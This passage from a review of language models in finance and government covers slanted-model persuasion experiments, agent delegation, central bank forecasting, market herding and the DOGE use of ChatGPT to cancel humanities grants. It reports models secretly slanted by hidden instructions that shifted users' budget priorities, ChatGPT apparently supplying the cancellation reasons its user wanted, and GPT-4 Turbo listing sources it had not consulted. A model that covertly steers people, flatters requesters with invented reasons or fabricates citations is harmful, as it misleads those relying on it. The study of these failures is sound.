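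Participants changed their budgets after the conversation. Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 9.0) from their earlier budgets and gave veterans 5.5 points more (3.0 to 8.0). Republicans who talked to the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points (3.9 to 9.3) from their earlier budgets and raised education by 5.0 (2.6 to 7.4). In comparisons with the neutral model, 12 of the 16 differences (two parties, two slants and four services) were significant at the 5% level.

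The participants' priorities moved towards those of whoever had written the hidden instructions. This is a problem even though the final budgets weren't wrong, since people can reasonably disagree about schools and police. A mayor who checked every fact might have missed the shift. The three versions used similar persuasion techniques but emphasised different considerations, such as the sacrifices of veterans or the needs of vulnerable residents. Almost half of the participants asked the model for its opinion on the allocation.

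Recognising a model's bias did not seem to make people less susceptible to it. About 54% of those who talked to a slanted model recognised afterwards that it was biased, and Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference between their shifts and those of people who didn't recognise it. But the sample was small for this comparison, and they asked about bias only after the conversation, so awareness may still help. People who said they knew more than most about AI shifted less in some comparisons, though in the budget task the only evidence for this was two marginal results (p = 0.08 and 0.09). Fisher and colleagues recommend teaching people about AI, but they gave participants no teaching or warning, so the effect of either remains unknown.

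The study used an old model with a deliberately strong slant, and measured only the immediate effect of conversations that averaged five exchanges. A subtler problem can arise when a model supplies only a forecast. Green and Chen (2021) asked 2,140 laypeople to make simulated government decisions, some of them with a statistical tool's estimate of the risk. In decisions on home-improvement loans, seeing the estimate made people more averse to risk and reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. Asking a model only for a forecast makes the value judgement easier to see, but the risk figure may still change the official's own judgement.

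### People who delegate

A model can serve as an adviser, leaving the final decision to a person, or as a delegate, acting on the person's behalf. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a paper on negotiation, treats the choice among adviser, coach and delegate as part of a system's design. People who delegate exercise their control earlier, when they write the instructions.

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for agents that would buy and sell a used Toyota on their behalf. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so any deal in between left $4,000 to share. If the agents failed to agree, neither side gained anything. Everybody had the same goal, since a larger share meant a larger bonus. People could run as many trial negotiations as they liked before submitting their instructions.

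The results varied at least as much as when people bargained with each other directly. The text of the instructions accounted for about 63% of the variation, and the writers' personal characteristics for about 17%, although the agents had no information about those characteristics. Better models made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the skill of instructing an agent well "machine fluency" and expect it to become a new source of inequality. Similarly, in Choukhmane and colleagues' simulations of financial advice, prompts from people who had already used AI for financial guidance led to about 5% more wealth at age 60 than prompts from people who had not.

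Practice runs can improve instructions for selling a car, but they cover only the situations a person thinks to test. Buchanan and Foster point out that people can't state their preferences in advance for every decision a delegate will face. The model's defaults fill the gaps in the instructions, and the person has to notice from the results that something is wrong.

For one week in December 2025, Claude agents in Anthropic's *Project Deal* bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office. The test compared two models. Practical Ecommerce reports that results differed between them and that users failed to notice when they had done worse, which suggests that people can have difficulty judging how well a model has served them. The sample was unusual because the participants all worked in one office and used their own employer's product. But a person who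 sees only her own deal has nothing to compare it with, and the same is true of most clients of a financial adviser.

### Does a human reviewer make a flawed tool acceptable?

Many policies on government algorithms rely on a person to catch the algorithms' errors. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that they do harm. He cites evidence that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, because they accept bad advice, reject good advice and rarely know which is which. In his view, requiring human review therefore gives false reassurance. It lets an agency adopt a tool it could not otherwise defend, and when the tool fails, the official who approved its output gets the blame.

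Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that the agency's proposed form of oversight works in practice. It could use the algorithm only after the public had been able to review and approve that case.

His premise about human ability has a counterexample. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had given staff some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could draw on the call itself and on administrative records, whereas a participant forecasting the number of flights had little except the assistant's answer. The case shows that people can correct a tool when they have independent information, but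 not that they catch most errors.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that besides correcting errors, a reviewer may give reasons to the person affected, slow down a hasty process or take responsibility for the result. An official who catches few errors could therefore still be worth having. This point counters the claim that oversight is useless, but it does not resolve the complaint about misplaced blame, because Green objects to holding a reviewer responsible for a tool she cannot judge.

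Sterz and colleagues (2024) set out conditions for effective oversight, including the power to change the outcome and enough understanding of the situation. On this view, a failed experiment is evidence only against the arrangement it tested. Green could accept that, because he wants agencies to prove that their arrangement works. The main disagreement is then about what an agency may do before it has that proof. The experiments support Green here, because people's corrections depend so much on the task and on what else they know that an agency can't assume its own staff will succeed. But an agency would also need evidence to remove the reviewer, and the Pennsylvania case is a warning against doing so by default.

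### Tested designs

Several experiments have compared ways of presenting advice, mostly outside finance and government. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of a simulated AI system. In some versions, people had to make their own choice before seeing the system's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions in these versions than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away, but they still accepted some. They also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, so a firm that chooses designs by user satisfaction may remove them.

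In both the pension and the budget experiment, all participants made their own allocation before receiving the advice, and the advice still changed their allocations. Neither study had a group that skipped this step, so they cannot show whether it reduced the effect. The initial allocations did make it possible to record how far the advice changed each decision, which an ordinary approval form does not do.

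In an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), 404 people answered medical questions with a language model's help. When the model's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Such phrases help only if they accompany answers that are likely to be wrong. Chen and colleagues found that models' confidence intervals for share returns were too narrow, so an investor who relied on them would be too sure of the forecast.

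*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* suggests that fluent explanations make a model's advice seem more credible. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas links to sources made them rely less on wrong ones. Choi and colleagues added a short rationale to half of their pension recommendations and detected no effect on how closely people followed them, though participants could not ask the model questions.

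Sources help only if the model has consulted them and the reader opens them. GPT-4 Turbo listed sources for its inflation forecasts that it had not consulted. Some errors also lie in the reasoning. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, lists financial misconceptions as well as outdated information among the recurring failures in models' share recommendations. A reader can catch an old figure by checking a dated source, but needs some knowledge of finance to spot a misconception.

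Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Allowing adjustments can therefore help reduce unjustified rejection of a model's advice, but it does not by itself help people find errors. An official who is allowed only a small adjustment could also feel in control of a forecast she has barely changed.

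### Untested proposals

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* proposes that several models audit advice before a person relies on it. A second model might catch an arithmetic error or an unsupported causal claim, but models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes. The second model's approval could also make the person less careful, so an experiment would have to measure the person's final decision as well as the auditors' accuracy.

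A simpler use of a second model would be to show its recommendation next to the first model's. Choi and colleagues had two very different portfolios based on the same information, but each saver saw only one. Seeing both would have shown savers how much the advice depended on the choice of model. It is unknown whether they would then think harder about their own tolerance for risk or just choose a portfolio between the two.

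Giving reviewers time and authority to refuse a model's advice plausibly helps them catch errors, but the evidence is weak. The Pennsylvania staff overrode wrong scores even though they needed approval to do so, but the approval rule was not randomly assigned, so their record can't show how many more errors they would have caught without it. An agency could test this by planting known errors in a sample of recommendations, as Schoenegger and colleagues did with their poor assistant, and randomly varying how long officials have for each case and whether they need permission to refuse. It would also have to count how often officials rejected sound advice, since an official who refuses everything would catch every planted error.

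## Use by investors, banks and central banks

Central banks use the term "artificial intelligence" for several methods, and their best-known AI forecasting systems are not language models. The European Central Bank and the Czech National Bank rely on random forests, which find patterns in tables of figures but cannot interpret text or answer questions. Their track records are therefore weak evidence of how well ChatGPT forecasts.

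### Random forests for inflation and growth

A random forest averages the forecasts of many decision trees, because a single tree is unreliable. Each tree is built from a random part of the data and sorts past months with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether wage growth was above 3%. To forecast inflation, the tree finds the past months with the same answers as the present one and averages the inflation that followed them.

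The European Central Bank's model, which Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes described in 2023, is a variant called a quantile regression forest. It keeps the whole spread of past outcomes:

*F*(*y*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ **1**[*y*ᵢ ≤ *y*]

Here *y*ᵢ is the inflation that followed past month *i*, and *w*ᵢ is that month's weight, which is larger the more often the trees group it with the present month. If months followed by inflation of 2.5% or less carry 60% of the weight, the forecast probability of such inflation is 60%. In this basic form, the model can't forecast a rate higher than any in its training data, which is a weakness when inflation starts rising to a record high.

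The bank's staff have used the model as one of several tools since the end of 2022, according to *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, 2026). The model uses 60 indicators of expectations, costs, economic activity and financial conditions. Staff compare the official projection with the model's range from the 16th to the 84th percentile. A projection near the bottom of the range is a sign that inflation may turn out higher than projected.

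In the second and fourth quarters of 2025, the model's range for core inflation lay mostly or entirely above the official projection, and inflation was 0.2 percentage points higher than projected. The projection was more accurate when it was closer to the middle of the range. This record is useful, but two of the model's developers helped write it up, and it covers only four quarters. That is too few to check whether the range misses about one outcome in three, as a range of this width should. The model's forecasts are also updated several times a quarter, while the official projection is published once, so the model's later forecasts used newer data.

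The model supplies only a forecast, and the bank's Governing Council sets interest rates.

The Czech model estimates growth in the current quarter from indicators such as electricity consumption and truck traffic. EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026) reports that the model is a random forest of 1,000 simple models. The bank has compared its estimates with those of the bank's economists since 2023, giving both the same data on the same day. The model's average error was 0.22 percentage points and the economists' was 0.21.

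The bank ran this comparison in real time, but it covered at most 15 quarters, too few to establish that the economists and the random forest forecast equally well. The economists combined all the bank's models with their own judgement, so if those models included the random forest, the two should have similar errors. The governor predicted that the random forest would soon be better, but the economists' 0.01-point lead doesn't support that.

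The bank also uses quantile regression forests, which Michl (2026) listed in *Governor's Lecture at MIT* as its AI-based method for forecasting Czech inflation that year.

### The Czech test of OpenAI o1 and Grok 2

The Czech National Bank also tested language models in 2025, according to Lupa.cz's *ČNB založila sekci pro AI*. The bank's *First use of AI in inflation forecasting at the CNB* describes how staff followed Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici's method and asked OpenAI o1 and xAI's Grok 2 to forecast Czech inflation a year ahead, as of each quarter from early 2019. The table gives root mean squared errors in percentage points. The last column, calculated from the published figures, leaves out the eight quarters of high inflation.

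| Forecaster | All outcomes, 2020 to autumn 2024 | High inflation, spring 2021 to early 2023 | All other quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.28 | 7.94 | 1.53 |
| Grok 2 | 6.19 | 9.05 | 2.57 |
| Financial market analysts | 6.63 | 9.99 | 1.82 |
| The bank's core model | 5.48 | 8.41 | 0.65 |

OpenAI o1 had the lowest error overall, but the eight quarters of high inflation account for about 95% of its total squared error. In the other eleven quarters, its typical error was more than twice the core model's. The bank's staff suggest that o1 could be an early indicator of rising inflation, because it forecast a persistent increase for most of 2021 while the analysts expected a quick return to target.

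That suggestion needs a real-time test. OpenAI and xAI released these models in 2024, when most of the outcomes were already public, and the only safeguard against the models recalling them was an instruction in the prompt. In *ChatMacro*, a similar advantage in retrospective tests disappeared when forecasts were made in real time. The Czech National Bank warns that the models are less reliable on data outside their training set and that their forecasts are hard to replicate. It recommends them only as support for analysts.

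### BISTRO

The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, has built a forecasting model that could be mistaken for a language model. *BISTRO* (2026) introduces the model, which has the same name, and likens it to a "ChatGPT" for economic time series. The model uses the transformer, the design behind language models, but its inputs and outputs are numbers. It doesn't process news, and users can't ask it for advice.

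A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to process each item in a sequence in relation to the others. In a sentence, attention uses the words around "bond" to determine whether it means a security or a family tie. In a series of inflation figures, it determines how much each past stretch of data counts towards the forecast. BISTRO processes the data in blocks of 32 days. It is based on MOIRAI, a general model trained on over 27 billion data points from fields such as energy and health care. The bank's researchers fine-tuned MOIRAI on macroeconomic data to create BISTRO.

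BISTRO uses the same fixed weights for every task, so users don't have to estimate a new model each time, as they would with an ordinary forecasting model. They supply a history, such as 20 years of Czech inflation, and get a forecast. They can also add the oil price or the exchange rate without re-estimating the model.

#### The 2021 inflation surge

The researchers compared BISTRO's forecasts of American inflation with those of MOIRAI and of a first-order autoregression, a simple benchmark that assumes inflation returns to its average at a steady rate:

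Forecast *h* months ahead = *m* + φ^*h*(*y* − *m*)

Here *y* is the latest inflation figure, *m* is the long-run average and φ is the share of the gap between them that remains after a month. If the average is 2%, inflation is 5% and φ is 0.9, the forecast for a year ahead is about 2.8%. The benchmark forecast is much the same whatever caused the rise.

In March 2021, before the surge, all three models forecast inflation near 2%. In June, after the first high figures, the autoregression forecast a steady decline and MOIRAI a faster one, while BISTRO forecast that high inflation would last longer. In September BISTRO forecast a slower decline than the other two, and in December it forecast that inflation would rise and stay high, which is close to what happened.

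This test is weaker than it looks, because BISTRO's training data included 2021 and 2022. The researchers disclose this in a footnote but argue that BISTRO had not memorised the outcome, because it was trained on the series without labels and as monthly changes, and because a model that had memorised the surge would have reproduced it exactly. But BISTRO could still have learned from the surge that inflation keeps rising after such a start, without memorising the figures. The autoregression had only the data up to each forecast date.

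The better evidence comes from tests on 1995, 2005, 2015 and 2023–24, which the researchers kept out of the training data. For the United States, BISTRO beat both the autoregression and MOIRAI at three, six and twelve months, but not at one month. In the euro area, it did about as well as MOIRAI. In emerging economies, it beat the autoregression at medium horizons. Results for other advanced economies were mixed, partly because of large errors for Britain and New Zealand in 2023–24.

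BISTRO's training data ended in 2022, so only the last of these four periods came after it. For the other three, the model had been trained on data from later decades, which forecasters at the time did not have. None of the four periods includes the start of a surge like that of 2021, so there is not yet a clean test of BISTRO's most striking result.

#### Scenarios and their limits

BISTRO can also forecast inflation for an assumed path of another series, such as the oil price. A 9% rise in the oil price affected BISTRO's inflation forecast more than three times as much as a 3% rise, and a 3% fall had a smaller effect than a 3% rise. MOIRAI's forecasts did not change with the oil price.

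The researchers state that a central bank can't use BISTRO in the same way to set its own interest rate. If the bank enters a higher rate, BISTRO forecasts higher inflation. This happens because central banks raise rates when inflation is high, so BISTRO has learned from the data that the two move together, but not that higher rates reduce inflation.

BISTRO also forecast the interest rate that would normally accompany the high inflation after 2021. The forecast depended on the length of history, which the user chooses. BISTRO forecast rates near zero when given 12 years of data, mostly from a time of low inflation and rates close to zero, but a sharp rise when given data back to 1986.

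### Language models that read, draft and write code

Central banks use language models mostly for work with text and code. Slides by Nakamura of the Bank of Japan describe a system that uses a language model to derive a price index from the comments in a government business survey. Another system searches reports from the bank's headquarters and 32 branches to answer questions such as how a conflict in the Middle East would affect Japanese firms. In a third, an agent for each financial market drafts a market report from data and news, and the bank's economists edit the draft.

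The Czech bank tested a similarly narrow task, sorting products from an online supermarket into the categories of the consumer price index. A model turned each product name into a list of 3,072 numbers, with similar products getting similar numbers, and a program assigned each product to the nearest category. The result matched the shop's own classification for 89.2% of products at a medium level of detail and 80.1% at the finest. Either classification may be wrong, but a person can check the category of any single product, while an inflation forecast can't be checked until the year is over.

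Some researchers want to use text to improve forecasts. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with LLM Speaking Fed's Dialect* (Oh, Shintani and Goshima, 2026) describes a plan to adapt language models to the Federal Reserve's vocabulary and test whether they forecast inflation better than an autoregression that uses no text. Colombia's central bank remains the clearest example of a central bank taking inflation forecasts directly from language models. It produces these forecasts daily and treats them as an experiment.

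#### Checks on a coding agent

*MaRCo@BIS* (Perez-Cruz, 2026) describes MaRCo, a system in which a language model runs econometric models for central bank economists. The language model is an ordinary coding agent, which writes and runs code on request, and the forecast comes from the econometric model it runs. MaRCo gives the agent plain-text workflow files, a verified dictionary of standard model specifications, and a tested library of reference material.

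The written workflow, verified dictionary and tested library address different errors. Without guidance, an agent might skip a step, such as checking whether a series has a trend. The workflow lists the steps in a form that an economist can read and correct. An agent might also make a small mistake in specifying a familiar model and still produce results that look normal. With the dictionary, it can look up the specification instead of recalling it from training. The library reduces the amount of new code it has to write.

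Correct code can still give a misleading result. Shin (2026) points out in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* that coding agents let researchers search through specifications quickly and with little effort, which gives them more room to make choices that readers don't see. Suppose an agent tries 20 independent indicators that have no connection with inflation and tests each at the 5% significance level. The chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An economist who sees only that one will believe she has found a useful indicator. A dictionary of correct models doesn't prevent this, since an agent could run every entry and report only the best result. The economist also needs a record of everything the agent tried.

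### Banks and asset managers

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that three quarters of the financial firms surveyed used some form of AI. That figure covers all types of AI, so it does not show how many firms took advice from chatbots. Foundation models, the category that includes language models, made up only 17% of reported uses. The most common purpose was improving internal processes. Some 55% of uses involved a degree of automated decision-making, and 2% were fully autonomous. Almost half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. These figures are two years old, and the share of language models has probably risen since.

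In the best-documented cases, a language model finds and summarises information for a professional who makes the decision. Morgan Stanley's assistant searches the bank's research for its financial advisers. OpenAI, which supplied the model, claims that over 98% of adviser teams use it, but this figure doesn't measure whether clients get better advice. Norway's sovereign wealth fund uses Claude to query its data and analyse earnings calls. In Anthropic's 2025 announcement of its financial services product, the fund's chief executive estimated a productivity gain of about 20%, equivalent to 213,000 hours. That is roughly a fifth of the hours the fund's 700 or so employees work in a year, so the hours seem to be the same estimate in another unit, not separate evidence for it.

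In 2024 Bridgewater, an American hedge fund company, opened a fund of almost $2 billion in which machine learning is the main basis for investment decisions. The fund combines Bridgewater's own models with language models from outside suppliers, so even a good return wouldn't show what the language models had contributed.

Independent evidence on returns is scarce. In *Generative AI and Asset Management* (2024), Sheng, Sun, Yang and Zhang inferred which hedge funds relied on generative AI from how closely their trades followed signals that ChatGPT extracted from earnings calls. After ChatGPT's release, those funds earned risk-adjusted returns 2 to 4 percentage points a year higher than other funds did. But funds with more skilled staff or better data may have been quicker to adopt generative AI, so it may not have caused the difference. The result is also hard to reconcile with the trading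 tests, in which models working alone earned no significant excess return. One possible explanation is that language models help investors who already know what to look for.

### Retail customers

Unlike a fund manager, a private investor who consults a chatbot has no colleague to review the decision. In a 2025 survey of 11,000 retail investors by the broker eToro, 13% said they already used tools such as ChatGPT to choose or change investments, and about half said they would consider it. eToro sells trading services to retail investors, and people who answer its surveys may be keener on new tools than most savers.

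Trading records offer evidence that doesn't depend on what people report. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (2024) that trading volume in American shares fell during ChatGPT outages, especially for companies that had just been in the news. Outages have little to do with any one company's prospects, so the fall suggests that some investors had been using ChatGPT to interpret news and trade on it. The finding doesn't show who these investors were or whether their trades made money.

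### When many firms get similar advice

A recommendation that is sensible for one investor can cause trouble when thousands receive it at once. Suppose *N* firms each place orders that vary with a standard deviation of *s*, and the correlation between any two firms' orders is ρ. The standard deviation of the total is

*s*√(*N* + *N*(*N* − 1)ρ)

For 100 firms whose net orders each have a standard deviation *s* of $10 million, the standard deviation of their combined net orders is $100 million if the orders are unrelated, because most purchases and sales cancel out. It rises to about $330 million if the correlation between firms' orders is 0.1, and to about $710 million if it is 0.5. The market then has to absorb much larger swings even though no firm trades more.

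The danger that investors with similar holdings will force one another to sell is older than language models. In the second week of August 2007, several American hedge funds that used statistical models to select shares suffered large losses within days. Khandani and Lo concluded in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* that one or more funds had probably sold their holdings quickly, which pushed down the prices of shares that other funds held for similar reasons and forced those funds to sell too.

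Language models could make positions more alike because a few companies supply them. In the British survey, the three most common suppliers accounted for 44% of the model suppliers that firms named. Switching supplier may not make positions much less alike. OpenAI's and Google's models showed similar risk aversion in Choukhmane and colleagues' tests, and the share recommendations in Carlin and colleagues' tests were also similar.

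#### The herding experiments

Herding means ignoring one's own information to copy others. Cipriani and Guarino (2009) tested for it in a laboratory with financial professionals, who traded one after another in an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader saw the past trades and a private signal that was right 70% of the time.

The price starts at 50. If the first trader gets a good signal, the asset is worth 70 to her on average, so she buys, and the price rises to about 70. If the second trader then gets a bad signal, it cancels the first trader's good one, so his best estimate is 50 and he should sell. If he copied her, he would pay about 70 for something worth 50 on the evidence he has. The price already contains the information in earlier trades, so nobody gains by following them.

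In a second version, the price-setter doesn't know whether anything has happened to change the asset's value, so prices respond more slowly. After two purchases the price might be only 60, although the two good signals behind them imply a value of about 84. A trader who then gets a bad signal should lower that estimate to 70. This is still above the price, so herding is rational and the trader should buy anyway.

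In a Federal Reserve paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee repeated the experiment with language models as the traders. The models herded less than the professionals had and relied more on their private signals. Hansen and Lee conclude that wider use of AI advice might lead to fewer bubbles caused by people following the crowd. Telling the models to maximise profit could still induce them to herd when herding was profitable.

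The experiment gave every trader an independent signal, so its result does not establish whether AI makes markets safer. If the asset is worth 100, the chance that five traders all receive a bad signal is 0.3⁵, or about one in 400. If all five get their signal from the same model's reading of the same news, the chance is 30%. With a bad signal, all five would sell together without herding, because each would be following her own information. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, warned of this risk in 2024, saying that widespread use of the same models and data could increase correlations in trading. That warning is compatible with the experiment's result, since models may copy each other less than people do and still make the same mistake.

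#### Shared risk aversion in a sell-off

Similar attitudes to risk can add to a fall in prices even if every forecast is correct. The textbook rule for dividing savings between shares and a safe asset puts 62.5% into shares when the expected excess return is 5%, the standard deviation is 20% and the risk aversion coefficient is 2. If bad news raises the standard deviation to 30%, the rule reduces the proportion in shares to 28%, and an investor following it would sell more than half of her shares.

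One investor can easily sell shares when variance rises. If all investors follow the same rule, nobody is left to buy, and prices have to fall until shares are attractive enough to hold again. In this example, the expected excess return would have to rise from 5% to 11.25%. This increase equals the risk-aversion coefficient times the fraction of the portfolio held in shares times the rise in variance, so doubling everyone's risk aversion doubles the increase and makes prices fall further. In a mixed market, a pension fund with a fixed allocation would buy as prices fell and cushion the drop.

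A change in the model could start a sell-off without any bad news. If an update raised the coefficient behind its advice from 2 to 3, the recommended share would drop from 62.5% to about 42% for every client who asked.

The danger is greater when each investor's best choice depends on what others do. If a fund pays departing investors today's price and then has to sell assets cheaply to raise the cash, the remaining investors bear the cost, so it is better to leave early if others are about to leave. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper on AI and financial stability, cites the economic literature on such situations, known as global games. If all the fund's investors received a model's forecast of withdrawals, the forecast could help cause them.

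It is uncertain how far present models would behave like this. GPT-5.2's advice to households mostly concerned new savings and left existing holdings alone, so clients who followed it would not have joined a wave of selling, but they would not have bought shares from the sellers either. Firms with different mandates may also get different trades from the same model. In the car negotiations that Imas and colleagues ran, the text of people's instructions explained most of the variation in results. Neither finding comes from a market under stress, where an agent that manages its own positions under a loss limit could act quite differently from a chatbot that a saver consults once a year.

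## Use in government spending decisions

In April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants for research and education in the humanities, worth over $100 million, after an official entered grant descriptions into ChatGPT. This is the best-documented case of a language model being used in a public spending decision, because the grant holders sued and obtained emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. A federal judge in New York used these records to reconstruct the process in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026).

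In this case, ChatGPT classified grants as related or unrelated to a topic and made no forecast. Anyone could have checked its answers against the grant applications the same day.

### How officials chose the grants

At the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), expert panels, staff and a council that includes 26 private citizens normally review a grant application before the chair decides. The agency had rarely taken back a grant. Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only a couple of cases, in which the recipient had broken the grant's terms.

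In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated each grant awarded since January 2021 as having a high, medium, low or not applicable connection to these subjects. On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit in the president's office, met the NEH's leaders and soon took over the review. Both men were in their twenties and had no experience of government, grant administration or judging humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "equality" and sorted grants into lists called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

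Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had marked not applicable. He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from the agency's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The reply had to begin with "Yes" or "No", add a brief explanation and stay under 120 characters. Fox gave no definition of DEI and was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications or looked at the projects' websites.

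Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings and sent the lists to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, who didn't know that ChatGPT had written the reasons. In an email on 1 April, McDonald objected that a project should keep its money if the stated reason showed no DEI component. He added that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. DOGE sent the cancellation notices from an address outside the agency, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. The cancellation lists contained about 1,477 grants, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years remained.

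### What ChatGPT answered

The table shows some of the projects that ChatGPT linked to DEI.

| Project | Reason ChatGPT gave |
|---|---|
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | It celebrates the architecture and culture of the period |
| A history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes | It shows how the industry influenced city officials |
| A scholarly edition of ancient Roman laws | It helps people understand Roman history and law |
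| Digitising Boston Pops concert broadcasts from 1958 to 1979 | It shares cultural heritage |
| An exhibition pavilion at a whaling museum | It aims to create an inclusive experience |
| A documentary on the Colfax massacre | The event affected Black civil rights |

ChatGPT's answers about plastics, Roman law and the Albany house are wrong by any ordinary definition of DEI. McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. This is plausible, but it is a guess. A researcher could test it by giving the model the same descriptions with a neutral question, such as which of ten topics each project belongs to, and counting how often it picks DEI.

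The required format may also have made the answers worse. A reply that starts with "Yes" commits the model to an answer before it has written any explanation. Unless the model reasoned before replying, the explanation could only justify that answer, not improve it.

For the documentary, by contrast, "Yes" is a defensible answer to Fox's question. The film is about the Colfax massacre, the worst single incident of anti-Black violence during Reconstruction, the period after the American Civil War, so it has some relation to diversity. That answer is a poor reason to cancel the film, but a more capable model would probably have given it too. Fox's question was at fault because it counted even the slightest connection to DEI and left the term undefined. Nobody can calculate an error rate for ChatGPT here either, because there is no agreed correct answer to whether most humanities projects are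 "related at all to DEI".

#### The missing loss function

Even a well-defined classification doesn't settle whether to cancel a grant. Suppose that cancelling a grant that should continue costs *C*, and keeping one that should end costs *K*. If *p* is the probability that the grant should end, cancelling it has the lower expected cost only when

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *K*)

If wrongly cancelling a grant is three times as bad as wrongly keeping one, officials should cancel only when they are more than 75% sure. A question that counts any relation at all to a topic suits an official who thinks wrongly cancelling a grant does almost no harm. Some recipients had taken a year's leave from their jobs to do the funded work. When a lawyer asked Cavanaugh whether he regretted that people might have lost income, he said that cutting the federal deficit from $2 trillion to nearly zero was more important,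 according to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026). Saving $100 million would reduce a $2 trillion deficit by 0.005%.

#### A reviewer without power

In experiments on automation bias, people overlook a machine's errors, but McDonald did notice errors. When lawyers showed him ChatGPT's reason for cancelling a project to digitise antique books with movable flaps, he said it mischaracterised the grant. He knew the field but had no power over the outcome. The government could not name a single case in which Fox, who did have that power, had disagreed with ChatGPT's reason and spared the grant.

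DOGE could cancel a grant even when ChatGPT had correctly answered "No" to whether it related to DEI. By McMahon's count, DOGE cancelled 1,057 grants only because it had identified them as related to DEI, and the cancellation lists included about 420 others. McDonald testified that he understood the aim to be a "clean slate", as far as possible, for grants made under President Biden. Perfect classification would therefore have saved few of these grants, and the model's mistakes caused less of the damage than the absurd examples suggest.

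### The ruling of 7 May 2026

McMahon found the cancellations unlawful on three grounds, none of which required ChatGPT's answers to be wrong.

The first concerns authority over the grants. Congress gave the NEH's chair the power to award grants with the advice of the council, and it made any consequences after an award depend on the recipient's conduct. It gave DOGE no power over the grants. The government maintained that McDonald had made the final decision, and Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* also describes him as the official who cancelled the grants. But McDonald had written to Fox that "it's your decision", and he could not explain in his deposition why some grants had survived and others had not. The president's orders gave DOGE only an advisory role, and the government had told the Supreme Court in another case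 that DOGE's authority was purely advisory.

McMahon also ruled that the cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The government may choose its own message, and it argued that it need not subsidise every form of expression. She accepted that principle but held that NEH grants pay for the grant holders' speech, which the government can't punish for its viewpoint. Congress had told the agency to support work on the culture of minority and tribal communities, but DOGE counted such work against a grant. McMahon also held that it was unconstitutional to cancel grants because of their association with the Biden administration.

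The third ground is equal protection under the Fifth Amendment. Fox had used search terms for race, ethnicity and sexual orientation, and in hundreds of cases ChatGPT's only stated reason was that a project concerned a particular group. When asked why the Colfax documentary counted as DEI, Fox testified that it focused on a single race. The government denied classifying grants by protected characteristics, but McMahon said the evidence plainly contradicted that denial.

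#### "ChatGPT's doing"

The government also suggested that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's work and not its own. McMahon rejected this argument, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had selected the tool, written the question, set the criterion and adopted the answers. Her reasoning seems right, and it would also apply to a more accurate model, because officials would still choose what to ask it and what to do with the answers.

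The grant holders also argued that the process was arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. McMahon did not decide that claim because they had already won on other grounds. The ruling therefore sets no standard for how accurate a model must be, or how closely an official must check it, when an agency with proper authority uses one for a lawful purpose.

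#### Remedy and appeal

The judge permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations. She ordered it to withdraw the termination letters but did not require it to pay the grants immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. On the day of the ruling, it was unclear whether the government planned to appeal, according to WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026).

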